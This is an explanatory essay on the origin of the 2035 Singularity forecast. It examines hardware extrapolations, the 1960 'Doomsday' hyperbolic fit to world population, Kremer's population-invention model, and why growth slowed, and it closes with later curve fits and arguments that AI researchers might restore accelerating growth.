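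In both articles, Moravec wrote that machines had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which is almost exactly a doubling every two years. At that rate, a hundred PCs would match his estimate of the brain by about 2022. A single PC would need a millionfold improvement, which would take 40 years, from 1995 to 2035. Moravec wrote only "less than fifty years", and his 1995 article came too late to be the source of Eder's date, but somebody who relied on his figures could easily have reached 2035 without Eder.

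### Why matching the hardware does not supply the software

The FAQ writer went further than Moravec and said that computers "aren't terribly smart right now" *because* the brain has 50,000 times their power. But power was not the only thing missing. A hundred PCs with enough memory could have run a human-level program at one fifty-thousandth of normal speed, taking about 14 hours for each second of thought, if anyone had had such a program.

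Faster hardware might still help people find the program. An experiment that takes a minute on brain-equivalent hardware would take about five weeks on those hundred PCs, and researchers who wait that long for each result will not try many ideas. Slow hardware could therefore hold back software research for decades, even if fast hardware alone would not be enough for success. The FAQ calculation does not include the time needed to finish the software once the hardware is fast enough.

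Other forecasters tried to allow for the possibility that software would lag behind hardware. AI Impacts lists a 1988 article in which David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 but thought human-level AI might take another twenty years, which would put it at about 2037. Moravec made his 1978 forecast conditional on software development keeping pace with hardware. In 2015, Richard Sutton gave software an even chance of following within a decade of sufficient hardware. None of them could derive the delay from a trend as regular as the one in computing power, so they had to use judgement.

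People on the Extropians list knew about the problem. In a July 1998 exchange titled *Re: The Singularity*, the same subject line as Eder's post, Dan Clemmensen described extrapolation as "just playing with numbers". He called the productivity of software and hardware development "horrible", though he thought a breakthrough was not unreasonable. Eugene Leitl replied that evolutionary methods might replace the programmers' work. He was encouraged by experiments in which variation and selection rewired a reconfigurable chip, so that no person had to design the circuit. This approach would reduce the need for human insight, but it would probably increase the demand for computing power because each generation needs testing.

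Uploading was another way around the problem, because someone could copy an existing mind without understanding how intelligence works in general. But they would need a very detailed map of a living or preserved brain, and a good enough account of how each kind of neuron behaves. The FAQ expected nanotechnology to provide the tools, so this answer to the software problem depends on a second technology arriving on time.

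### Nanotechnology and self-replicating machines

Nanotechnology was a separate reason to expect an early Singularity. Krieger and colleagues report that some people thought it would cause the Singularity, and that Drexler was said to expect this "much sooner than 2035". In the FAQ's entry on nanotechnology, the writer says atomically precise machines could arrive in as little as ten years, barring world wars or great economic upheavals, but guesses 20 or 25. The entry seems to date from the mid-1990s, which would put that guess at roughly 2015 to 2020.

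If nanotechnology arrived then, the hardware calculation would hardly matter. The entry predicts computers "millions of times more dense and fast" than those of the day, enough to close a 50,000-fold gap in one step rather than through the steady two-year doubling that leads to 2030.

According to the same entry, Tim May, another member of the circle, had argued that the main difficulty was finding profitable uses for the intermediate technologies, because each stage had to earn the money for the next. Without these "oases of profitability", investors might never pay for the later stages, even if engineers could show that the final machines were possible.

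In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen treated nanotechnology as one of several technologies that could each bring on a Singularity alone. He considered the assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, to be the decisive step. He also thought that a new superhuman intelligence could develop all the other technologies itself. If it stayed hidden at first, people would see all the technologies arrive at once and might never learn which had come first.

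The last route the FAQ describes is the self-replicating machine. At some point engineers will have the tools to design a machine that can build a copy of itself, and a limited investment in the first one will then bring an ever-growing return. If each machine made one copy a year, there would be about a thousand after ten years and a million after twenty, as long as materials and energy lasted. Even if a machine did only 99 per cent of the work of making a copy, the same human effort would produce a hundred times as many machines, because people would only have to do the remaining 1 per cent. Growth would then be limited by how fast people could do their share.

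This would change how much wealth people have but would not by itself produce a superhuman mind. It fits the FAQ's definition of the Singularity much better than Vinge's. The writer gives no date for it, so it offers no independent support for 2035.

### How common was the guess?

The FAQ's phrase "most common guess" does not come from any survey, and other accounts of the period differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky did recognise the date, although his own 1996 calculation had pointed to 2021. In a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published in March 2000, which he later reposted as *Re: What is the singularity?*, he wrote that the "most famous projection" had compared Moore's law with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at 2035. He called it obsolete "on both counts", presumably meaning the pace of hardware and the brain estimate. He was just as dismissive of a forecast that materials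 science would reach the level of single atoms in 2040.

Munafo remembers a different date. He writes that Extropians of the late 1990s expected the Singularity in about 2027, an average of several predictions, and that by 2014 the expected date had moved to nearly 2045. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) gave a range of 20 to 140 years ahead, or 2021 to 2141, depending on which expert one asked. So 2035 was certainly a well-known guess, but the only evidence that it was the most common one is a single unsigned sentence.

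In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *Extropy* co-founder Max More noted that people who regard the Singularity as a specific point in time sometimes put it "at around 2035", when they expect AI and nanotechnology to be "in full force".

More did not adopt the date. He accepted that computers would probably match the brain's power by about 2030, but wrote "I remain to be convinced" that superhuman intelligence would immediately follow. Kurzweil replied that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too, and that by 2029 researchers would understand it well enough to recreate its abilities. He pointed out that they had already modelled at least two dozen of its several hundred regions. His reply at least addresses software, but the number of regions modelled is little guide to how hard the rest will be to model or how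 the regions work together.

More also thought that most projections ignored economics, politics and culture. He said businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for productivity to rise noticeably in the mid-1990s. He expected a similar delay between powerful hardware and its effects. His own range for the Singularity was 2020 to 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century, when he would be in his eighties or nineties. He hoped he was being "unduly pessimistic".

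## How can a population curve give a date?

Eder's other argument for 2035 was based on world population, which seemed to have grown hyperbolically. A hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a specific date, which anyone can calculate from two population figures. An exponential curve has no such date, so the hardware calculation needed an estimate of the brain's power.

### The "Doomsday" paper of 1960

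The best-known calculation of this kind came from the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that they suspected of merely copying another. They then looked for the curve with the smallest total squared error, and found

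*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the calendar year. The singular date is therefore 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The typical gap between the curve and their data was about 7 per cent.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. The resulting S-shaped curve levels off, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. But people can communicate, so they can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be a more effective coalition and grow faster. Von Foerster and his co-authors based their curve on this tentative hypothesis and estimated from the data how strongly the growth rate depended on population size. In their fit, the growth rate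 was almost exactly proportional to the population.

They gave the singular date a margin of 5.5 years either way, roughly 2021 to 2032. They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960, they said, they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. That percentage is rather misleading because it is measured in calendar years. On their curve, the population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the 69 years left before the singular date.

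The fit also seems worse for the distant past. The formula gives about 95 million people for AD 1, whereas the four sets of estimates used by the economist Michael Kremer range from 133 million to 300 million for around that time. The formula is much closer for 1900 and 1950, when it gives 1,480 million and 2,430 million. The set that Kremer (1993) mainly relied on in *Population Growth and Technological Change* has 1,625 million and 2,516 million for those years. The curve still fit well when Eder wrote his post in 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was ahead of it in 1994.

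### How seriously did they mean it?

The exact day was a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87, given to two decimal places, could mean any day from 12 to 16 November, and the margin of error was eleven years wide. Von Foerster and his coauthors picked Friday the 13th, which would also be his 115th birthday, according to the date of birth in his *Understanding Understanding* (2003). They used the same formula to estimate that "Adam" had lived about 200 billion years ago, and noted that not even astronomers thought the universe was that old.

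The warning about population growth was serious. Under the title, the authors wrote that population would approach infinity on this date *if* it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They hoped to add to the controversy over population control between optimists, who expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and pessimists, who expected famine. They conceded that technology had always kept up before, so people would not starve, but wrote that "They will be squeezed to death." Each person would have about two square metres on the day before the singular date, by their formula and their figure for the Earth's land area.

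They therefore wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and thought the level mattered less than finding a way to keep to it. In 1960 this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. They also mentioned space travel, and regretted that the travellers could not be allowed to return.

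Fifteen days later, the magazine Science News left out the joke and ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). *Science* returned to the subject the following March in *Doomsday* (1961), by Robertson, Bond and colleagues, an exchange that included the three original authors and six other scientists.

### Where the date comes from

The exponent 0.99 is so close to 1 that rounding it changes little and makes the mathematics much simpler. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the population, so that it equals *N* ÷ *C* for some constant *C*. The number of people added each year is the growth rate multiplied by the population:

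d*N*/d*t* = *N*² ÷ *C*

The easiest way to solve this equation is to follow 1 ÷ *N* instead of *N*. When *N* rises by a small amount d*N*, 1 ÷ *N* falls by d*N* ÷ *N*². It therefore falls at a rate of (*N*² ÷ *C*) ÷ *N*² = 1 ÷ *C* a year. The two *N*² terms cancel, so 1 ÷ *N* falls by the same amount every year, however large the population becomes. Its graph is the inverse-population line, which is straight and slopes down to zero at some date *T*:

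1 ÷ *N* = (*T* − *t*) ÷ *C*, or *N* = *C* ÷ (*T* − *t*)

Substituting this into *N* ÷ *C* gives a growth rate of 1 ÷ (*T* − *t*). A population on this curve that is growing at 2 per cent a year is 50 years from its singular date, and one growing at 4 per cent is 25 years from it. Any population on the curve doubles each time half the remaining time passes.

### Working out the date from two figures

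Kremer's figures for world population are 2.516 billion in 1950 and 5.333 billion in 1990. Dividing 1 by each gives 0.3975 and 0.1875, a fall of 0.21 in 40 years, or 0.00525 a year. If the fall continued in a straight line, it would reach zero 35.7 years after 1990, in about 2026, the same year as in the 1960 paper.

Other pairs of years from the same source give other dates.

| Years used | Population (millions) | Line reaches zero |
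|---|---|---|
| 1900 and 1950 | 1,625 and 2,516 | 2041 |
| 1900 and 1990 | 1,625 and 5,333 | 2029 |
| 1950 and 1990 | 2,516 and 5,333 | 2026 |
| 1970 and 1990 | 3,693 and 5,333 | 2035 |
| 1980 and 1990 | 4,450 and 5,333 | 2040 |

If growth had been exactly hyperbolic and the figures were exact, every pair of years would give the same date. But the line fell more steeply between 1950 and 1990 than between 1900 and 1950, and it became less steep in the 1980s as growth began to slow. Errors in the figures also change the date. For 1900 and 1950, Kremer's own figures give 2041, while two of the other data sets he reprints give 2050 and 2052. Even rounding his figures to 1.65 and 2.5 billion moves the date from 2041 to 2047.

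Comparing the populations of 1970 and 1990 gives 2035 almost exactly, and these were natural years to choose in 1993. But other pairs of years give almost any date between 2026 and 2041. Using all the data doesn't settle the date either, because the analyst still has to decide how far back to go. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, found a hyperbola only from about 1700 onwards, with a singular date of 2030. So 2035 was a fair reading of the curve, but the population figures gave no good reason to prefer it to a date several years earlier or later.

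### Why more people might mean faster growth

A good fit to the past is weak evidence about the future unless there is some reason for the trend to continue. The usual reason given is the feedback loop from the Extropians' FAQ, in which more people produce more inventions and the inventions support more people.

The 1960 paper does not model this loop, though people often read it as if it did. In his essay *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander credits von Foerster with a model in which each person has some chance of making a discovery. Von Foerster and his coauthors wrote only that either people had always developed enough technology to feed themselves, or the population had always grown large enough to master its technology. They did not say which.

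Kremer published a full model in August 1993, a few months after Vinge's talk. Its simplest version combines two older ideas:

- Technology limits population, as Thomas Malthus had argued. When incomes rise above a certain level, people have more surviving children until there are enough extra mouths to bring incomes back down.
- Each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions. Everyone can use an invention at once, and it costs no more to invent something for a billion people than for a thousand.

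If *A* is the level of technology, *p* the population and *g* the research productivity of each person, technology grows at the rate *g* × *p*. Population grows faster than technology because labour accounts for only part of what a farm produces. Doubling the number of workers on the same land does not double the harvest, so it takes less than a doubling of technology to feed twice as many people. Kremer wrote the growth rate of population as the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of output, which he put at about a third at most. With a share of a third, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people. Combining the two rates gives

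growth rate of population = *g* × *p* ÷ (land's share)

This is the hyperbolic law again, with *C* equal to land's share divided by *g*. Unlike the 1960 paper, this model explains why the growth rate should be proportional to the population.

The model assumes that an inventor improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention instead added a fixed amount, the growth rate would rise more slowly, roughly as the population to the power of two-thirds. The modeled population would still become infinite at a finite date, but 1 ÷ *N* would no longer follow a straight line, so the two-point method would give the wrong year.

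Kremer's model applies to the world as a whole. It doesn't predict that populous countries will be richer or more inventive than small ones, because countries borrow technology from each other. Kremer pointed out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented by at least as many people.

### Testing the model against history

Kremer divided the last million years into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with its growth rate. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. This implies a *C* of about 190 billion, close to the 179 billion in the 1960 formula. The fitted line also passed almost through zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. In this version of the analysis, population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates.

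That percentage overstates the evidence, since growth was tiny for most of the period and the last few decades largely determine the fit. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the slope hardly changed, but the share fell to 62 per cent. Growth also had long interruptions, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests reduced the world's population, and it did not grow between 1600 and 1650. The acceleration is clearer over longer spans, with average growth rising from 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600.

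World totals cannot easily show why growth sped up, because some other cause could have driven the rise in both population and technology. Kremer therefore looked for regions that had been largely isolated from one another to compare. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between several regions. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have been more advanced by 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

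| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

According to Kremer, technology levels followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even some of the mainland's tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that the five regions had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order at random.

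This is better evidence for the loop than another curve through world population, because it compares places that could not copy each other. But five regions are a small sample, and Kremer judged their technology himself rather than measuring it on a scale. A large landmass also tends to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so area could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. Matching the Old World also required an effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as he had found in the world figures. He suggested that poor estimates of early population and differences in land might explain part of the mismatch.

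The comparison therefore supports the claim that more people lead to faster progress much better than it supports the exact equation, which is needed to calculate a singular date.

### From population to technology

Eder and Heylighen both used the population curve as an argument about technology. AI Impacts reports that Eder also reached 2035 from hardware, and he may have thought that each argument confirmed the other. The agreement is weak evidence, because it was easier to choose inputs that gave similar dates than inputs that gave very different ones. The hardware method could give any date from 2007 to 2043 with defensible inputs, and the population method gives dates from 2026 to 2041 with one set of figures.

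Heylighen's reasoning on Principia Cybernetica Web is easier to follow. He took the inverse-population line "until recently," extended it, and found that it reached zero around 2035, though he did not list the figures or years he used. He compared the point where population becomes infinite to the inside of a black hole, where known laws fail. He also wrote that scientific discoveries doubled about every 15 years and that the doubling time was getting shorter, so knowledge might also be growing hyperbolically.

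This step relies mainly on a resemblance between two curves. Heylighen gave no series of doubling times for knowledge, so there was no line to extend to a date. The closest substitute was a chart by Peter Peeters of the delay between about a dozen discoveries and their practical use. Its line reached zero in 2000, but inventions still took time to reach their users when Heylighen last revised the page in 2002. He also reported that Peeters had used the method to "predict" the First World War and two recessions, but that the Second World War did not fit.

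Heylighen acknowledged most of this. He called such models metaphors and saw little sense in arguing over 2029 or 2035, since another variable or range of data could give a different date "or none at all". He still expected a fundamental transition in the first half of the twenty-first century because several trends seemed to point there. He argued that knowledge, unlike population, might become practically infinite because it does not use up finite resources. But the people and machines that produce knowledge do use them, so its growth still has limits.

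### What can happen at the singular date?

Population must stop following the curve well before the singular date, because people can only have so many children. If every couple raised six children to adulthood, the population would triple each generation, which is growth of about 4.4 per cent a year if a generation lasts 25 years. A hyperbolic curve reaches that rate 23 years before its singular date, so a curve leading to 2035 would have to fail by about 2012, even with unlimited food and space. Because the trend cannot continue until 2035, that date is not a forecast of when something will happen.

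The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) argues that a hyperbolic trend is still informative because it must give way to a different mode of operation. This is correct, but the new mode could be as ordinary as parents deciding to have fewer children. Heylighen knew that growth was already slowing when he wrote, and he called the slowdown "a revolutionary event". If so, the revolution began decades before 2035, without superhuman intelligence.

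Kremer's model connects population and technology more strongly than Heylighen's comparison does. In its simplest version, technology becomes infinite on the same date as population, because each depends on the other. For the same reason, the model no longer gives a date if population levels off. A constant number of inventors would improve technology by a constant percentage each year, which is exponential growth. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and richer parents have fewer children. He mentioned infinite population only in a footnote, as an outcome this change would prevent.

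After population had left the curve, a date for technology would require technology to speed up its own growth without help from a growing number of people. Kremer calculated that for this process to account for the historical pattern by itself, a doubling of technology would have to make its growth rate eight times higher. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, and its growth rate had not risen by nearly that much. But his test covers a period when nearly all inventors were people, so it cannot settle what would happen if machines could do the inventing.

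## What became of the population argument when growth slowed?

The 1960 formula gives an infinite population in the middle of November 2026, but when Friday 13 November passed, a little over eight billion people were alive. The UN's estimate that summer was about 8.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* (2026) cites 8.2 billion from the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation. The formula had failed long before then. For 2020 it gives 26.6 billion people, more than three times the real number.

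### How population left the curve

On the 1960 curve, the growth rate in year *t* is almost exactly 1 ÷ (2026.87 − *t*), so it keeps rising. The real rate was above the curve's rate in 1960 and far below it by 2020.

| Year | Growth rate on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth rate (% a year) | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
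| 1990 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 14.6 | under 1 | 26.6 | 7.85 |

The actual rate for 1960 is an average from Kremer's population figures for 1950 to 1970, and the rate for 1990 is an average from his figures for the 1980s. The rate for 2020 comes from the Ukrainian site bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026). Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) gives the World Bank's population figure for 2023 as 8.062 billion. Three years of growth at just under 1 per cent a year would put the 2020 population at about 7.85 billion.

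*End of the World Today?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) puts peak population growth at about 2.3 per cent, in 1963, while *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts it at 2.1 per cent, in 1970. Both figures are well above the curve's rates for those years. A hyperbola growing at 2.3 per cent in 1963 would become infinite in about 2006, so for a few years the population seemed to be on course to reach that point sooner than the curve predicted. The curve's rate passed 2 per cent in about 1977. Actual growth was slowing by then, and it averaged only 1.7 per cent between 1974 and 1987.

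Total population took longer to fall below the predicted path because it had risen above it in the 1960s. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the fall to around 1993, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). In *1960*, Scott Alexander wrote that population left the path in 1961, which is roughly when the growth rate stopped rising but three decades before the total fell behind.

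This delay made the curve look better than it was. When Eder posted his argument for 2035 in 1993, the world's population matched the 1960 formula almost exactly. But the curve required growth of nearly 3 per cent that year, and the real rate was well under 2 per cent.

The two-point method also shows the change. The inverse of the population, in billions, was 0.1875 in 1990 and about 0.1274 in 2020, a fall of only 0.002 a year. At that pace it reaches zero in about 2084, whereas the figures for 1970 and 1990 gave 2035. Thirty more years of data moved the date 49 years later. Using 6 billion in 1999 and the World Bank's figure for 2023 gives about 2093.

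Some critics had expected the forecast to fail much sooner. The Week quotes Harold F. Dorn, who wrote in *Science* two years after the paper that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The forecast did fail, but later than Dorn expected. MacEachern points out that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). According to IBTimes UK, the demographer Peter McDonald told ABC News that fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead, which partly excuses both the paper and its critics.

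### Why growth slowed

Growth slowed mainly because of the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows faster until birth rates follow. The 1960 paper appeared during this period of faster growth. Better medicine, sanitation and nutrition were keeping more children alive, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* explains, and parents had not yet started having fewer.

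Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, the German demographer Frank Swiaczny told dpa-AFX. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists contraception, women's education and the higher cost of raising children in cities among the usual explanations. It also lists the fall in child mortality, which had at first sped up population growth but later helped slow it, because parents no longer needed extra births to be confident that some children would survive.

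Since the 1960s, much of the world has become richer and had fewer children, which breaks the link between resources and births that Kremer's simplest model depends on.

Population will keep rising for some time because the large generations already born are still reaching childbearing age. The UN (2024) projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall by 2100. It therefore expects growth to have stopped by the time the 1990–2020 line reaches zero. The summary of the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

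The peak may come sooner. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie notes in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) that China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024, and describes a UN low-birth scenario in which world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick extend present trends and get a similar peak of about 9 billion in 2056, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026). They think global fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026. Wood Mackenzie expected new UN projections in July 2026, but press reports in November still used those from 2024.

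### New fits to an old curve

People kept fitting hyperbolas after population growth slowed. Johansen and Sornette fitted a more flexible version of the 1960 curve to UN population estimates for the years 0 to 1998. They let the growth rate depend on any positive power of the population, so they had to estimate both the power and the singular date. The two are hard to estimate separately because a change in one can offset a change in the other. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the acceleration, but later dates fitted recent centuries better and early centuries worse. When they let the date vary freely, the best fit put it at about 2078.

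They then added a wave to the curve, with ups and downs that get shorter as the singular date approaches. They argued that physical systems close to a breaking point often behave this way, and that the wave could explain irregularities that would otherwise look like noise. With the wave, they estimated a date of 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. But a curve with more adjustable numbers will almost always fit better, whether or not the wave is real. The economic evidence was also less consistent than the shared date suggests, since fits without the wave had given 2067 and 2068 for two American stock-market indices.

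Johansen and Sornette read the date as the sign of a change of regime, not of an infinite population, and thought the change had perhaps begun when growth peaked in 1970. They described the roughly 80 years between that peak and 2052 as only about 4 per cent of the period they had studied. Like the identical figure in the 1960 paper, this percentage is misleading because it counts calendar years.

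Anders Sandberg had read an earlier version, which gave 2058, plus or minus five years. In *A (not very convincing) singularity paper*, Sandberg (2000) told the Extropians list that equations like these were bound to produce a singularity *somewhere*. He also complained that the population data predated the slowdown in birth rates, and he found the argument about waves even less convincing.

His complaint about the equations is nearly right. The formula contains a singular date, so fitting it always produces one, and only a large error or a very distant date would show that the formula is wrong. The published version included data up to 1998 but still used one accelerating curve for the whole period, even though growth had been slowing for almost thirty years. Sandberg also noticed a practical danger. Anyone who took the singularity for a coming ecological and economic disaster would have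 good reason to cut the feedback loops behind progress.

The physicist Yakovenko had data up to 2023, which included the slowdown. He concluded that no single hyperbola fits the last 12,000 years. By his account, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, and then growth sped up gradually until about 1700. If population had stayed on that path, it would have become infinite in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and population moved onto a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030.

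On Yakovenko's curves, someone with perfect population figures in 1690 would have been wrong about the date by 1,100 years. That counts against the 1960 paper's claim that even Charlemagne could have roughly predicted it. In his essay *1960*, Alexander similarly imagines economists from ancient Egypt onwards plotting the world economy's doubling time and always finding that it pointed to the early twenty-first century.

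Yakovenko attributes the break around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels. He points out that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. More people burning more fuel would produce the same pattern, so it does not establish which caused the other. If fuel did cause much of the acceleration, however, the past three centuries are weaker evidence of what additional inventors can do.

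To describe the years after 2000, he replaced the straight inverse-population line with a curve that approaches zero and turns back:

1 ÷ *N* = √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²) ÷ (263 billion)

Far from 2030, the 32 has little effect, and the formula is close to the old hyperbola. In the formula, population peaks in 2030 at 263 ÷ 32, or about 8.2 billion, then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

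The formula matches the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but its forecast already looks doubtful. The UN's estimate for 2026 is slightly above the predicted maximum, though the World Bank figures that Yakovenko used run a little lower. For 2053, the formula gives about 6.7 billion people, compared with 8.9 billion in the UN's low-birth scenario. The steep decline comes from the symmetry of the square root, and the calculation doesn't include how many children people have or how long they live.

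### Lists of milestones

Another group of fits uses important events instead of people. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took a list of milestones that Kurzweil had borrowed from the forecaster Theodore Modis, beginning with the formation of our galaxy. He divided one year by the time from each milestone to the next, which gives a rate of milestones per year, and looked for the curve that fitted best. He found

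rate = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − *t*)

The fit accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027. Korotayev stresses that both dates are close to the one in the 1960 paper. He also corrects Kurzweil, who called this acceleration exponential.

The agreement is less surprising than it looks. If someone lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, simply because people remember more about recent times, each wait for the next event is nine-tenths of the time remaining until the present. The rate of events then follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite on the day the list was made. The constant in Korotayev's formula similarly means that each milestone comes about halfway between the previous one and 2029. Modis and Panov made their lists in the early 2000s, so they could have arrived at dates a little after that even if history followed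 no such law.

The formula also implies one major shift every thousand years around AD 29, one every hundred years around 1829, and about one a year by late 2026. Few people would say that a new era has begun every year since 2020, and Korotayev didn't expect that either. He reads the date as an inflection point after which change gradually slows, and he sees nothing in the curve to support the explosion that Kurzweil predicted.

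### Can machines take the place of people?

The slowdown refutes the idea that population growth was driving technology towards a singularity in 2026 or 2035. It also removes one of Eder's two arguments, but his other, an estimate from computer hardware, never depended on population. The feedback loop behind the curve is harder to dismiss because people still make inventions and inventions still create wealth. However, the extra wealth no longer leads to more people.

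In *1960*, Alexander asks whether something else could complete the loop. He credits most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and calls the essay very speculative. He starts with a graph of the world economy's doubling time, which fell for thousands of years and then stopped falling around 1960. Alexander attributes this to industry having begun to put its wealth into machines rather than people. Tractors can do the work of more farmers, but "tractors can't invent things". Research then depended on a population that was no longer growing hyperbolically, and the singularity was "cancelled".

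The fall in birth rates cannot have slowed invention in the 1960s, because someone born in 1965 would not have started a research career until about 1990. Alexander's partial answer is that most inventions came from a few rich countries whose populations had levelled off earlier. He also mentions that easy discoveries run out, and that a growing share of people became researchers. The first trend would slow invention and the second would speed it up, but he doesn't estimate the size of either.

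AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers if money can buy machines that do research. Suppose that technology, *A*, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of machine researchers, and that the world spends a fixed share of its output on them. If output rises in proportion to *A*, so does the number of machines. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to *A*, which is the hyperbolic law again, without any growth in population.

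The result depends on how quickly discoveries become harder. If the research needed for the next 1 per cent improvement rises in proportion to *A* to the power *b*, the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power 1 − *b*.

- If *b* is less than 1, growth keeps accelerating towards a singular date.
- If *b* is exactly 1, a doubling of technology doubles the research needed for the next improvement, and growth is exponential.
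- If *b* is more than 1, growth slows down even though the number of machines keeps rising.

Cheaper computers would help, since the same money would buy more machine researchers. But we can't infer anything about the value of *b* from the slowdown in population growth.

Alexander's argument also depends on AI being able to replace researchers, not only help them. A commenter on *1960* expected AI to make researchers more productive long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed, but doubted that this would be enough for hyperbolic growth. If one AI doubles what a researcher can do, he replied, giving that researcher a second won't triple it. Such an assistant would raise the growth rate once, and then the number of people would limit it again. Another commenter answered that adding computing power had already produced significant advances in AI, although with diminishing returns. Alexander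 expected that even if machines could do the whole job, some other bottleneck would eventually appear.

### Using output instead of population

David Roodman, an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for the same pattern in economic output. In "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020), he fitted a model to the value of the world's annual output since 10,000 BC. According to Dylan Matthews's summary in Vox, the economy's growth rate rose with its size, as population growth does in the population law.

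Roodman also added chance to his model, making growth at each step depend partly on the size of the economy and partly on random shocks. These shocks can delay an explosion or bring it forward, so the model gives a range of possible dates with probabilities. One reader, replying to Roodman on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the result as a 50 per cent probability of an infinite explosion before 2047.

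The same reader thought the acceleration was no mystery, since more people make more innovations, and that everyone knew why the pattern had ended. He considered adding randomness a useful technical improvement, but one that gave no new insight into whether an explosion would happen. This seems fair as far as the date is concerned. The doubling time of output in Alexander's graph also stopped falling around 1960. In a model that fits one rule to twelve thousand years, the last sixty have to count as bad luck, though they might be the start of a different rule.

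Roodman's claim was more modest than the date suggests. He wrote that *if* historical patterns continue, another economic explosion will occur, most plausibly through AI, but output would not reach infinity. He took the model's tendency to explode as "a sign of instability in the human trajectory". Output might shoot up, collapse or follow a more complicated path.

Uncertain figures for the distant past are a further difficulty. Estimates of world population in AD 1 range from 133 million to 300 million, and Johansen and Sornette put the total at about 600 million by the seventeenth century. Average growth over that period was therefore 0.04 to 0.09 per cent a year, depending on the estimate. This uncertainty hardly affects a date that comes mostly from recent figures, but it matters for the claim that one law has held since the Stone Age, which requires knowing how fast population was growing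 then.

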